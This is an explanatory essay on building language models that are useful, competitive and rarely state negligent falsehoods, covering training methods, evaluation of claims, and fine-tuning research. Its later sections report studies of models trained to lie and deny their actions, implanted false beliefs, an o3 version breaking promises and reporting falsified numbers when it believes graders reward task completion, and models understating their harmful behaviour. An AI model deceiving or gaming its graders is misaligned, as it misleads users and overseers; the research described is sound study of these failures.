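# Competitive Truthful Language Models: Building Useful Systems That Rarely State Negligent Falsehoods

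## The goal and its three conditions

A competitive truthful language model is an AI system that does many kinds of work with text, does it about as well as the best systems of its day, and rarely states falsehoods it could have avoided. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that produce text by predicting which words come next. They write fluently whether or not the text is true, and the industry calls their false or unsupported claims hallucinations.

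In a January 2022 online essay, *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed building competitive truthful language models. Such a model has to be useful for a wide range of language tasks, competitive with the best systems available at the same time, and truthful, meaning that it rarely states negligent falsehoods in deployment. Hilton wrote the essay partly to explain an early attempt, the browser-assisted question-answering system that Nakano, Hilton and colleagues describe in *WebGPT*. Hilton saw the goal as practice for the harder problem of making artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks) act as people intend, and wanted researchers to work first on a goal with a similar structure that they could plausibly reach within a few years.

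The vocabulary comes from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which defines a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have understood this. Errors that no AI system of the time could have spotted do not count, though it takes some care to decide which errors those are.

Evans and colleagues also separate truthfulness from honesty, and write both as conditions on every statement S:

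- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.

Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a standard for AI systems. An honest system says what it believes, so one that believes the Earth is flat can say so and remain honest. There is also no settled way to establish what an AI system believes, whereas a judge can often check whether a statement is true. And if training rewards a false statement while also enforcing honesty, the system has an incentive to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion. Since no system that makes many statements gets all of them right, they count a system as truthful if it rarely states falsehoods and especially avoids negligent ones.

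### How developers make a chat model

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a large body of text. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the scale at trillions of tokens and hundreds of days of computing. Most of the text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages, supplies 85.3% of Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens that researchers released in full.

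The result is a pretrained model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, answered George W. Bush and then went on to mention John McCain, a deadline in a gambling law, the governor of Florida and a note on the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

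Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers continue next-token training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of questions, each followed by a good answer, and the model learns to reply instead of merely continuing the text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then works on whole answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores r(A) and r(B) into the probability that a person prefers answer A:

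P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The chat model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert also describes a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers, such as in mathematics. This stage uses a growing share of the computing that goes into leading models.

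### Why these steps do not aim at truth

In pretraining, the penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that 70 of every 100 web pages about smashing a mirror say that it brings seven years of bad luck. The average penalty is then lowest for a model that gives the superstition a probability of 70%, and a model that always corrected it would do much worse. Evans and colleagues report that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, gave answers repeating this superstition and the claim that people typically use 10% of their brains. In an argument they call speculative, they attribute these errors to the model's success at its training objective. They expect a larger model to make fewer mistakes in arithmetic, where GPT-3 failed to predict text well, but to keep repeating misconceptions that are common in its training text.

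*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test from the same period, supports this. It has 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. Those models are long out of date, but their successors are still trained first on web text.

Pretraining gives a language model a good deal of knowledge. GPT-3 answered 44% of questions correctly on a broad set of standardised tests, well above chance, and it tended to be more confident in the subjects where it was more accurate. But pretraining does not teach a model when to say "I don't know", because the people who wrote the training text said it when they lacked the answer themselves, which is not always when the model lacks it.

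Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model only to imitate, though on better examples, so its answers are as reliable as those examples. RLHF instead trains the model to give answers that people approve of. Lambert contrasts a request for a poem about a goldfish, where the choice between two answers is a matter of taste, with a question about who is president, which has a right answer. The reward model treats both cases alike. Lambert notes that the answer people choose is often just better than the alternative, and sometimes every answer on offer is wrong. In the formula above, truth affects the score only as far as the raters notice it and care about it. Evans and colleagues point out that checking a statement takes time, while anyone can see at once whether it is witty or appealing.

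The same method can instead reduce falsehoods if raters reliably penalise them, and Hilton expected this to help a lot in the short term. Verifiable rewards come closest to rewarding truth, but they cover only answers that a checker can grade, which leaves out much of what an assistant tells people about medicine, law or history.

### Useful, competitive and truthful

Usefulness has to be a separate condition because a system that says nothing never states a falsehood. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that such a system trivially meets the definition of truthfulness above. They compare truthfulness to soundness in logic, since a sound system asserts only truths, and usefulness to completeness, since a complete system can supply any truth on request. Evans adds in *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research proposals to which Hilton contributed, that a truthful system may also give vague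 answers or refuse to answer. The call therefore also asks for systems that are knowledgeable and candid.

Artificial Analysis, a testing company, runs a factual knowledge benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Its main index adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for hallucinations and does not penalize refusals. In one of its rankings, the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that small cannot know much, so it probably gets this rate by declining most questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a more informative comparison from November, which excludes models that answer fewer than 45% of the questions correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate in that comparison. Even among strong models, the most accurate one does not always have the lowest hallucination rate. On an older Artificial Analysis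 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

Competitiveness matters because most users will choose a rival if the truthful assistant is slower, more expensive or less capable, and they will then read the rival's falsehoods. Evans therefore asks that truthful models not cost far more to train or run than typical ones. Evans adds that a well-established truthful system could benefit more than its own users by helping people filter out deceptive text from other systems. Evans and colleagues also think that society will widely accept laws and norms of truthfulness only if truthful systems are available and practical.

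A system must be competitive with others of the same date, and a falsehood is negligent only by the abilities of AI at the time, so progress anywhere in the industry raises both standards. An assistant that met all three conditions in 2022 would fail today if it had not changed. The standard for competitiveness can rise a lot between two versions of one product. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, against 17.9% for Fable 5.1, and the newer model costs a fifth less per token.

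Hilton wanted researchers to solve the problem of models that are useful and competitive but not truthful. In 2021, Evans and colleagues thought GPT-3's falsehoods were mostly harmless, because the model was wrong so often that people knew not to trust it, and because its errors were seldom both believable and important. Neither reason applies to better models. Evans and colleagues worried most about systems whose makers optimise them for something other than truth, such as sales or clicks. Such a system can come to tell effective falsehoods without anyone intending it, and in private conversations it could mislead the people who know least about a subject while telling experts the truth.

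The damage so far is more mundane. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. Lawyers have relied on such models anyway. Voss cites a public tracker that had identified 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court ordered attorneys to pay more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. An AI system with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists, so an invented case is a fairly clear example of a negligent falsehood.

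### Hilton's medium-term target

Hilton turned the three conditions into a description of a system that researchers might build over the following few years:

- Users deal with the assistant through text messages alone.
- The assistant attempts any reasonable task that a person could do through text-based interfaces, with exceptions for harmful ones, provided that the task needs no side effects in the real world.
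- It is competitive with other systems of the same date.
- It expresses uncertainty about claims that might not be true, or at least users can configure it to do so. It does not typically hedge a claim where most people would find a hedge unreasonable.
- In ordinary use, 99.9% of its unhedged claims are not negligent falsehoods.
- If AI researchers who know nothing special about the system try to draw a negligent falsehood out of it, 90% of them fail within 10 rounds of messages.

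Hilton called the numbers indicative and said they might need revising. The 99.9% is the share of individual unhedged claims that pass, so it allows one negligent falsehood per thousand. A response usually contains several claims. If it makes ten unhedged claims and the errors are independent, the chance that it contains at least one negligent falsehood is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. The 90% is the share of researchers who look for a weak spot and fail to find one, so it allows one in ten to succeed. Ordinary use may never expose these weak spots.

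Both figures leave out hedged claims, so a model could reach them by attaching "I think" or "possibly" to every claim. Only the rule against unreasonable hedging prevents this, and Hilton gave no number for it, so anyone testing the target first has to decide how much hedging is too much.

The benchmark results above do not show how close current models are to the goal. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4.2% comes from a test of factual knowledge that counts all false answers, negligent or not, while Hilton's 0.1% is a share of claims in everyday use, where many questions are easy.

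Hilton thought building the system would take a lot of work but no fundamental insights. It could be enough to combine better pretrained models, the methods of WebGPT, some form of debate (in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge) and adversarial training (in which developers search for inputs that make the model fail and then train on them).

### How assistants have changed since 2022

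Hilton expected AI within a few years to do a large fraction of text-based tasks that need no specific expertise, no more than a few seconds of concentration at a time, and no more than about ten minutes in total. Systems now on sale go well past that. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 as able to work on loosely defined engineering problems for days, use tools, operate a computer, and coordinate hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of a model that each do part of a job.

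Hilton's description covers searching the web, since WebGPT already did it, but not acting on the world. Hilton thought developers should consider carefully before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects. Developers have since trained models on such tasks, and agents now change files and run programs for their users. A text-only assistant that met the 2022 description and did nothing more would therefore no longer be competitive, because it would do less than the assistants people now use.

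What counts as competitive has changed accordingly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A short question-and-answer exchange would not have tested whether the models could do this work.

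Longer work also makes a negligent falsehood more likely. A job that runs for days can produce a report with a thousand unhedged claims, some about the subject and some about the system's own actions, such as whether it ran a test and what the result was. At Hilton's rate of one in a thousand, again assuming independent errors, the chance of at least one negligent falsehood in that report is about 63%. A false claim from one subagent may also pass into the work of the others before a person reads it. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 guards against this on long runs by building controls and flagging results that do not reproduce, but its product page gives no rate for the false claims that remain.

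## Judging whether a statement is a negligent falsehood

Checking a model against Hilton's figure of 99.9% requires deciding which of its claims are negligent falsehoods. In the procedure Evans and colleagues describe, evaluators split a text into claims, work out what each one means, and decide whether it is unacceptably likely to be false. They then decide whether an AI system of the time could have known that. The evaluators may be experts, a large open group like Wikipedia's editors, or other AI systems. The full term for what they look for is "negligent suspected-falsehood", because nobody has a complete list of what is false.

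### What the text claims

A sentence can make several claims, and a book can make thousands. For example, a forecast of rain in New York and dry weather in San Francisco makes two. Evaluators judge each claim separately but consider the text before it, which can change the claim's meaning or contradict it.

Some claims have more than one reading. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest by volume. Evaluators weight each reading by how likely a listener is to understand the claim that way, score the accuracy of each reading from 0 to 1, and add up the weighted scores. If 90% of listeners take "biggest" to mean tallest, the claim scores about 0.9. In a conversation about which mountain contains the most rock, the same claim would score far lower. Because the weights depend on how listeners are likely to understand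 the claim, a developer cannot defend a misleading claim by pointing to a reading that hardly anyone would choose.

Evans and colleagues suggest that one group decide what a statement means and another judge whether it is true. The judges then all evaluate the same claims, and anyone who disputes a verdict can see whether they disagree about the meaning or the truth.

### Whether the claim is unacceptably likely to be false

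At this stage evaluators use everything known, including evidence that emerged after the system made the claim. How much doubt they accept depends on the subject and on how confident the system sounded. Users may want stricter standards for legal information than for television recommendations. Even a claim that is more than 50% likely to be true can be unacceptable if the system presented it as certain.

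Evans and colleagues care most about severe falsehoods, claims that any well-informed person would recognize as far from the truth. An AI system can avoid these without knowing everything, because it can decline to answer or say that it is unsure.

A full investigation of every claim would cost too much, so "Competitive Truthful Language Models" proposes several levels of review. Cheap software could check any mildly suspicious claim, and only doubtful or disputed cases would go further. At the top level, a panel of experts or a jury with time to study the subject would decide the case and publish its reasons. Developers would build the cheap software to predict what the top level would decide.

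### Whether an AI system could have known

Negligence depends on the information the system could reach, how well AI systems of the time understood the subject, and the standards of evidence in that field. The system's reason for making the claim does not matter, so evaluators don't have to work out its motives. That particular system's capability does not matter either, because otherwise companies could escape blame by deploying models that were weak or merely seemed weak.

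Evans and colleagues offer two tests. One compares a system's statement with the answers similar systems give in the same situation. Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells customers that a sunhat blocks almost all ultraviolet (UV) light, when it blocks only UVB, which is one part of UV light. The claim is negligent if almost all other AI sales assistants would give a significantly more truthful answer about the same hat, and "I don't know" counts as more truthful. This test works badly in a new field or one that a single system dominates, because there are too few other systems to compare with. It also fails if all the systems have the same incentive to exaggerate. Evaluators could then build their own comparison system, but doing this for every field would be expensive.

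The other test uses accuracy scores. Evaluators score the claim, and so does a panel of benchmark AI systems that developers have trained to predict the evaluators' scores. If both scores fall below a set threshold, the claim is a negligent falsehood. The panel should include many kinds of system, and their computing power should be limited to keep the standard fair. If the panel could spend a day on each claim, almost any quick answer would look careless. The same panel can serve many fields because it only has to score claims, not do the job of the system being tested. However, evaluators may find it harder to score single claims consistently than to say which of two claims is more accurate.

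The sunhat claim shows how the scores work, using illustrative numbers and a threshold of 0.5. Most listeners will take "UV light" to mean all UV light, but some may think only of UVB, the rays that cause most sunburn.

| Reading of "blocks almost all UV light" | Weight | Evaluators' score | Panel's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ultraviolet light | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| UVB only | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
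| Weighted total | | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Both totals are below 0.5, so the claim is negligent.

Now suppose the manufacturer had supplied a false test report, according to which the hat blocks every kind of UV light. The evaluators later learn that the report is wrong, so their score stays at 0.23. The panel sees only what the shop's assistant could see and scores the claim at 0.95. The claim is still false, but it is not negligent, because the assistant lacked the correct information and had good reason to trust the report. The verdict would change if the shop had a correct report but failed to give it to the assistant, because Evans and colleagues would then hold the shop responsible, much as if the assistant had known the truth.

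Probabilities need an exception. Suppose an assistant gives a 60% chance of rain, while the panel estimates 40% and the evaluators estimate 80%. The panel and the evaluators might both score "60%" as inaccurate, which would make it negligent, even though it is closer to the evaluators' estimate than the panel's is. A probability between the two estimates is therefore never negligent. The exception does not cover probabilities outside that range, such as 20%.

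### How the standard rises

Progress in AI makes both tests stricter. For example, a model might falsely claim that a 300-page contract contains no penalty clause. GPT-3 could read only a few pages at a time, so a panel from 2021 could do little more than guess, and might have scored the claim at 0.6. A current panel can read the whole contract and might score it at 0.03, so a claim that would have passed in 2021 is now negligent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that leading models hallucinate less than before, so a panel of such models should recognise more falsehoods. Evaluators can also raise the threshold. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.7 would add claims that both sides score at 0.6 to those judged negligent.

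This works only while evaluators understand a subject at least as well as the system they are judging. If the system knows more, they must either penalise correct claims they cannot confirm or accept whatever it states. In 2021 a group of human experts with enough time could outperform AI on almost any question, but Evans and colleagues expected this advantage to disappear one subject at a time.

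### Contested questions and hedged claims

Evaluators cannot even agree on a probability for some questions. Evans and colleagues give the examples of how minimum wages affect unemployment and how common life is in the universe. They would treat a confident answer to such a question as negligent whichever side it takes, and allow any answer that expresses enough doubt. Stating confidently that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment would be negligent, but an assistant could say that minimum wages do not seem to reduce employment much in most places and that many people read the evidence differently.

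A statement that gives a probability can still be overconfident. Someone who says that, after weighing all the evidence, God is exactly 72% likely to exist implies that further evidence would hardly change the figure. Evaluators can judge this statement negligent without deciding whether 72% is too high or too low.

The rule allows unpopular views. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues want to allow this because evaluators can be wrong about questions they consider settled. An assistant can also help with a contested question without taking a side, for example by reporting what surveys of economists have found.

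A system could satisfy both this rule and Hilton's figures by hedging everything, but Evans and colleagues expect users to find constant caveats irritating and to choose systems that use them sparingly. They also suggest that a system might have to state the consensus view whenever it disagrees with it.

Critics of the proposal doubt that a caveat makes a claim harmless. If an assistant is right 80% of the time when it says "I'm really not sure", regular users will learn to take the phrase to mean 80% confidence. Admitting ignorance can also mislead. If an assistant that knows chemistry very well says it has no idea whether a cleaning product is toxic, a user may conclude that the product cannot be very dangerous. Evaluators can measure how often claims with a given hedge turn out to be true, but it is harder to decide which questions count as contested, because people on each side of a dispute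 often regard it as settled.

### Why the standard is truthfulness and not honesty

Evaluators could avoid these disputes by judging honesty instead, but they would need a reliable way to read a system's beliefs. Evans and colleagues pointed out that a developer who wanted a system to lie undetected could build one that nobody can interpret. A network of systems may also produce a falsehood for which no single system is responsible. A company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that colleagues know to be false, and a product made of many AI components could do the same without any one of them being dishonest.

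The case against an honesty standard has weakened in one respect since 2021, when it was unclear whether language models had beliefs in any useful sense. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable models behave coherently enough for a description of their beliefs to predict what they do. Researchers can also measure honesty separately from accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), they ask a model a factual question neutrally, treat a consistent answer as its belief, and compare that answer with what the model says under pressure to deceive. Accuracy and honesty scores can differ a good deal. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86% for accuracy and 69% for honesty.

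It is still hard to tell what a model believes when it has learned to hide its beliefs. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to do something and then deny it. One kind of model reasoned privately that the user was a woman and used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, but told the user it had no information about their gender. The researchers tested three lie detectors that use a model's internal activity or word probabilities. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 50%. The detectors typically scored 81–85% on models that lied because a prompt told them to, but only 50–65% on the 13 trained models. Another AI model that read the trained models' written reasoning reached 82%, but its task was easier because the researchers had kept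 only cases where that reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

The other weakness of an honesty standard is the incentive to believe convenient falsehoods, which was only a theoretical worry in 2021. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) have since shown in *Believe It or Not* that developers can implant false beliefs. They fine-tuned a Llama model on 40,000 invented documents that presented a false claim as true, mixed with ordinary web text. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the correct 350°F, used the wrong temperature in other tasks. Most implanted beliefs survived a four-turn debate with another model that argued against them. Beliefs in blatant falsehoods were more fragile. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems,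 but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

Evans and colleagues thought the danger would be greatest if someone could change a system's beliefs on demand. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) comes close to this by training a small model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. On simple questions about false facts that were new to it, the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt 86% of the time, up from 9% before training. The researchers found no more sign in its internal activity that it represented these facts as false than when it recalled true ones. The beliefs were weaker than those produced by training on each fact separately, and the model gave them up more easily when a user pushed back.

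The negligence tests close this loophole, because evaluators compare the system's claims with those of other systems, not with its own beliefs. The model that recommends 450°F is honest, but ordinary assistants give 350°F, so its claim is negligent. Evans and colleagues still consider honesty tests useful as extra evidence. If a system is mostly truthful and its claims always match its beliefs, it probably didn't choose its rare falsehoods for their effect.

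### Whether "negligent" is too vague

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton concedes that negligent falsehoods are more ambiguous than falsehoods in general. Counting every falsehood would be simpler, but many only show that a model lacks knowledge, and a persistent questioner can always find the limits of what it knows. Hilton wanted a failure rate that stays very low even when people try to provoke errors, which is reasonable to demand only for errors the model could have avoided. For research, Hilton was content to work on plausibly negligent falsehoods and make reasonable judgments about the doubtful ones.

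Courts already work with similar terms. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American defamation law once made people liable for false statements whether or not they were at fault, but the modern trend is to require some fault, from simple negligence to recklessness. One legal argument extends this to language models on the grounds that the people who built them can be at fault. But a court hears one case at a time, with evidence from both sides, while training a model requires many quick judgments. Hilton thought the criteria proposed in 2021 were not yet precise enough to train on.

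A model's own answers are sometimes evidence that its falsehoods are negligent. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models whose developers train them to censor politically sensitive subjects. When the researchers asked one of the Qwen3 models about the Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in western China, it usually gave false answers but occasionally gave a true one. If a model sometimes gives the right answer, it was feasible for an AI system to avoid the wrong one. Evaluators can easily check for this by asking the same question many times, but this can't show whether an error that a model makes every time is negligent.

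### Truth and what judges accept

Another objection is that models can only be trained on judges' verdicts, not on truth itself. The easiest way to pass is to make claims the judges will accept, including false ones where the judges are wrong. For example, a panel of sixteenth-century physicians would have approved of bleeding a patient with a fever. Critics who raise this objection would call a system that meets the standard "credible" and reserve "truthful" for one that is right.

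The critics worry most about falsehoods that nearly everyone believes and would hate to give up. A company whose assistant contradicted one of these would face public anger and have a strong reason to change the assistant. If the company also wanted consistent answers, the assistant would then have to get related facts wrong too.

Training can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks its judges want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers took earlier and later versions of OpenAI's o3 model from the same line of training and implanted different beliefs about what the grader rewarded. These beliefs made little difference to the earlier version. The later version broke its promises 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. The same pattern appeared in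 a task where the model had to report falsified numbers to succeed. These tasks measured honesty, but a model that had learned to be truthful in the same way might be careful only where it expected someone to check.

Evans and colleagues propose that evaluators publish their reasons, hear evidence in favour of the claim, and keep re-examining many of their verdicts. This should correct mistakes that new evidence can expose, but it would do less about mistakes the public does not want corrected. The objection has little force for claims that anyone can look up, such as whether a court case exists, because evaluators will rarely be wrong about them.

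Critics also fear that people will trust certified systems too much, which would make any remaining deception more effective. Cotton-Barratt and Evans (2021), in *AMA on Truthful AI*, accept that this could happen, but are sceptical of leaving a problem unsolved in case people become complacent. They also doubt that people would learn to distrust AI if there were no standards. Developers will make systems fairly truthful on ordinary subjects anyway, because systems that constantly say absurd things are not very useful. Some people will then trust fluent, expert-sounding text, as the lawyers who filed invented cases trusted an uncertified system.

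### True statements that mislead

A system can deceive people without saying anything false. When a customer asks whether a used car has been in an accident, a dealer's assistant might reply that the car passed inspection last month. Evans and colleagues leave such answers out of the definition because it is much easier to set precise standards for what a system says than for everything that can mislead a listener.

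Their remedy is to ask follow-up questions, which they call truthfulness amplification. The customer can ask the assistant directly whether it knows of an accident. Users can also ask more general questions, such as "Would I change my mind if I researched this for a day?" or "Would an independent firm of auditors find the last few minutes of conversation misleading?" If the firm has a public record of past verdicts, the second question has a fairly clear answer, and a false reply is itself a negligent falsehood. A refusal to answer would be a warning sign.

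Follow-up questions also help find ordinary mistakes. Suppose a system has given a wrong answer, and a user asks three more questions, where a correct answer to any of them would expose the mistake. If the system gets each one wrong 10% of the time, and these errors are independent, the chance that the mistake goes undetected is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The chance is much higher if a single misconception causes all the wrong answers.

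A system's answers to questions about itself are less reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' accounts of their behaviour with what they do. When the researchers described a situation and asked a model how it would act, the correlation with its real behaviour was only 0.04, which is close to none. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. Casademunt and colleagues asked two censored Qwen3 models whether their last response contained inaccurate or biased statements. The larger model's confessions were useful, though it also confessed to some errors it had not made. The smaller one confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Both did better when the researchers presented the answer as another model's work, and came close to the accuracy of an uncensored model. A user who doubts an answer may therefore do better to paste it into a new conversation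 and ask for an assessment than to ask the system whether it was misleading.

Critics add that most people will not ask follow-up questions, and that a system with detailed knowledge of a user could predict whether that user will. Evans and colleagues propose that evaluators automate the questioning before release. Evaluators could train a model to ask the questions, and require that the system never lies to cover up an earlier mistake.

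### Political control of the judges

Whoever controls the judges influences what AI systems tell people. Evans and colleagues describe how a government or political party might appoint sympathetic judges to rule on politically sensitive claims. Later judges might follow these rulings as precedents or use AI systems that the first judges had approved, so the bias could last a long time.

Casademunt and colleagues put 90 questions on censored subjects such as the Tiananmen protests to larger models from three Chinese developers, and all three scored below 30 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness. The researchers had picked questions that a Qwen3 model answered badly, so the scores are weak evidence of accuracy on other subjects. But they show a weakness in judging negligence by comparison with similar systems. If evaluators compared a censored model only with others trained under the same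 rules, most would repeat the same falsehoods, and none of those falsehoods would count as negligent.

Evans and colleagues suggest several safeguards. Systems should be free to state almost any opinion with a suitable caveat. If some opinions were banned no matter how carefully a system hedged them, that would be an early sign of trouble. Judges should rely on evidence more than precedent. There could be several independent groups of judges, or a decentralised one like Wikipedia, though having more groups also makes it more likely that someone captures at least one.

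Critics think this is too optimistic. Many people accuse Wikipedia and universities of political bias as well. Open-source software projects and prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have a better record, but their participants soon find out who was right, which does not happen with a question like why one group earns less than another. Fact-checkers also have a lot of freedom in how they interpret a claim, and can take one politician's "no cases" literally while treating another's as a figure of speech. Weighting the readings would limit this freedom, because evaluators would have to justify their view of how listeners understand each claim.

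Supporters reply that political bias is a matter of degree, and that most questions people ask, such as those about software, chemistry or renting a flat, have no political side. Critics answer that a model trained by biased judges may no longer be trying to tell the truth, and that its other answers could suffer in ways that are hard to predict. The censored models had at least kept much of the knowledge that their developers had trained them to suppress. When Casademunt and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen3 model each question ten times, its answers contained 26% of the relevant facts. After they fine-tuned it on examples of honesty unrelated to Chinese politics, its answers contained 73%.

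## Fine-tuning a pretrained model to state fewer falsehoods

Pretraining rewards a model for matching web text, so the model also learns common misconceptions. This is why the models of 2021 did badly on TruthfulQA, and small models still do poorly on it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fine-tuned model that Meta released in 2024, on TruthfulQA. It answered 41.6% of the questions correctly, declined 10.8% and got 47.6% wrong.

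The same training objective can also produce errors that nobody ever wrote down. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, imagine a body of text in which "Brand A shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". For each mention of Brand B, the total penalty is

1,000 × −log P(red | Brand A) − log P(blue | Brand B)

A model that ignores the brand and gives "red" a probability of 99.9% has an average loss below 0.01 per sentence, and learning the rare fact would barely reduce it. If someone asks about Brand B, the model answers "red".

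Liu and colleagues try to correct this before fine-tuning begins. They collect the model's most likely wrong answers to a question and train it to prefer the right answer, while continuing ordinary pretraining on the correct facts. On PopQA, a test with many questions about obscure subjects, this raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B from 13% to 38%, compared with 30% for continued pretraining alone. Because no training run can cover every rare fact, most research on factuality concerns the fine-tuning stages, where developers can influence which claims a model makes with the knowledge it has.

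### Supervised examples and facts the model lacks

The good answers that a model imitates in supervised fine-tuning may contain facts that it never learned. Suppose an annotator writes a short biography of an obscure composer. If pretraining taught the model nothing about the composer, it can lower its penalty only by producing dates and places that it has no basis for, so fine-tuning trains it to make up plausible details.

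Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know, and Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They asked a model each question 20 times with different examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did, and dropped the rest. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other known facts.

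In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format and got 93% of the held-out facts right. As it began to learn the facts it hadn't known before fine-tuning, this fell to 78%. A model trained only on facts it already knew finished at 96%. Learning the new facts had made the first model give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly.

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might have learned to answer whether or not it knew, it might have run out of room for facts, or the new facts might have disturbed similar old ones. To tell these apart, they taught the model facts about invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points,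 while the codes lowered it by at most 4. A habit of answering regardless or a lack of room should have done similar damage in both cases, so the results favor the third explanation.

Their explanation treats the model's knowledge as a memory that links an internal representation of each subject to an answer. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the update also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similar the two representations are. Over many new facts, the chance of forgetting an old one is roughly

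P(forget) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

Here g is a decreasing function, m is the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival before fine-tuning, η is the learning rate and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the old fact. The formula predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, but not the exact amount. Kaplan and colleagues tested the predicted order with 10,000 new facts and four kinds of name, from codes to fully lifelike ones. The losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, rising with the names' similarity to real cities.

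They tested two remedies:

- **Self-distillation** adds a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities drift from those of an earlier copy of itself. The loss on known facts fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before.
- **Freezing** most of the network and updating only its attention layers, which move information between words, left the model at 93% on known facts. It learned only 1% of the new ones, so this suits developers who want to teach a style of answering and no facts.

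Self-distillation and attention-only training also worked on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. After training on 15,000 of these examples, the model's score on known facts had fallen 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation, and 0.9 with attention-only training. Attention-only training produced somewhat worse answers, though. Another AI model rated the trained model's answers above a reference model's 47.2% of the time after attention-only training, 50.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 52.3% after self-distillation.

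These experiments only count errors about facts that the model once knew, not how readily it makes things up about people who are unfamiliar to it. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Stick to What You Know*. They removed unknown facts from the training answers. For each factual claim in 3,468 human-written answers, another model wrote five questions, and the pretrained model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got an answer that agreed with it and at most two got an answer that contradicted it. About 79% of the claims that needed factual knowledge passed. A rewriting model then deleted the others, or replaced the whole answer with a refusal if too little remained.

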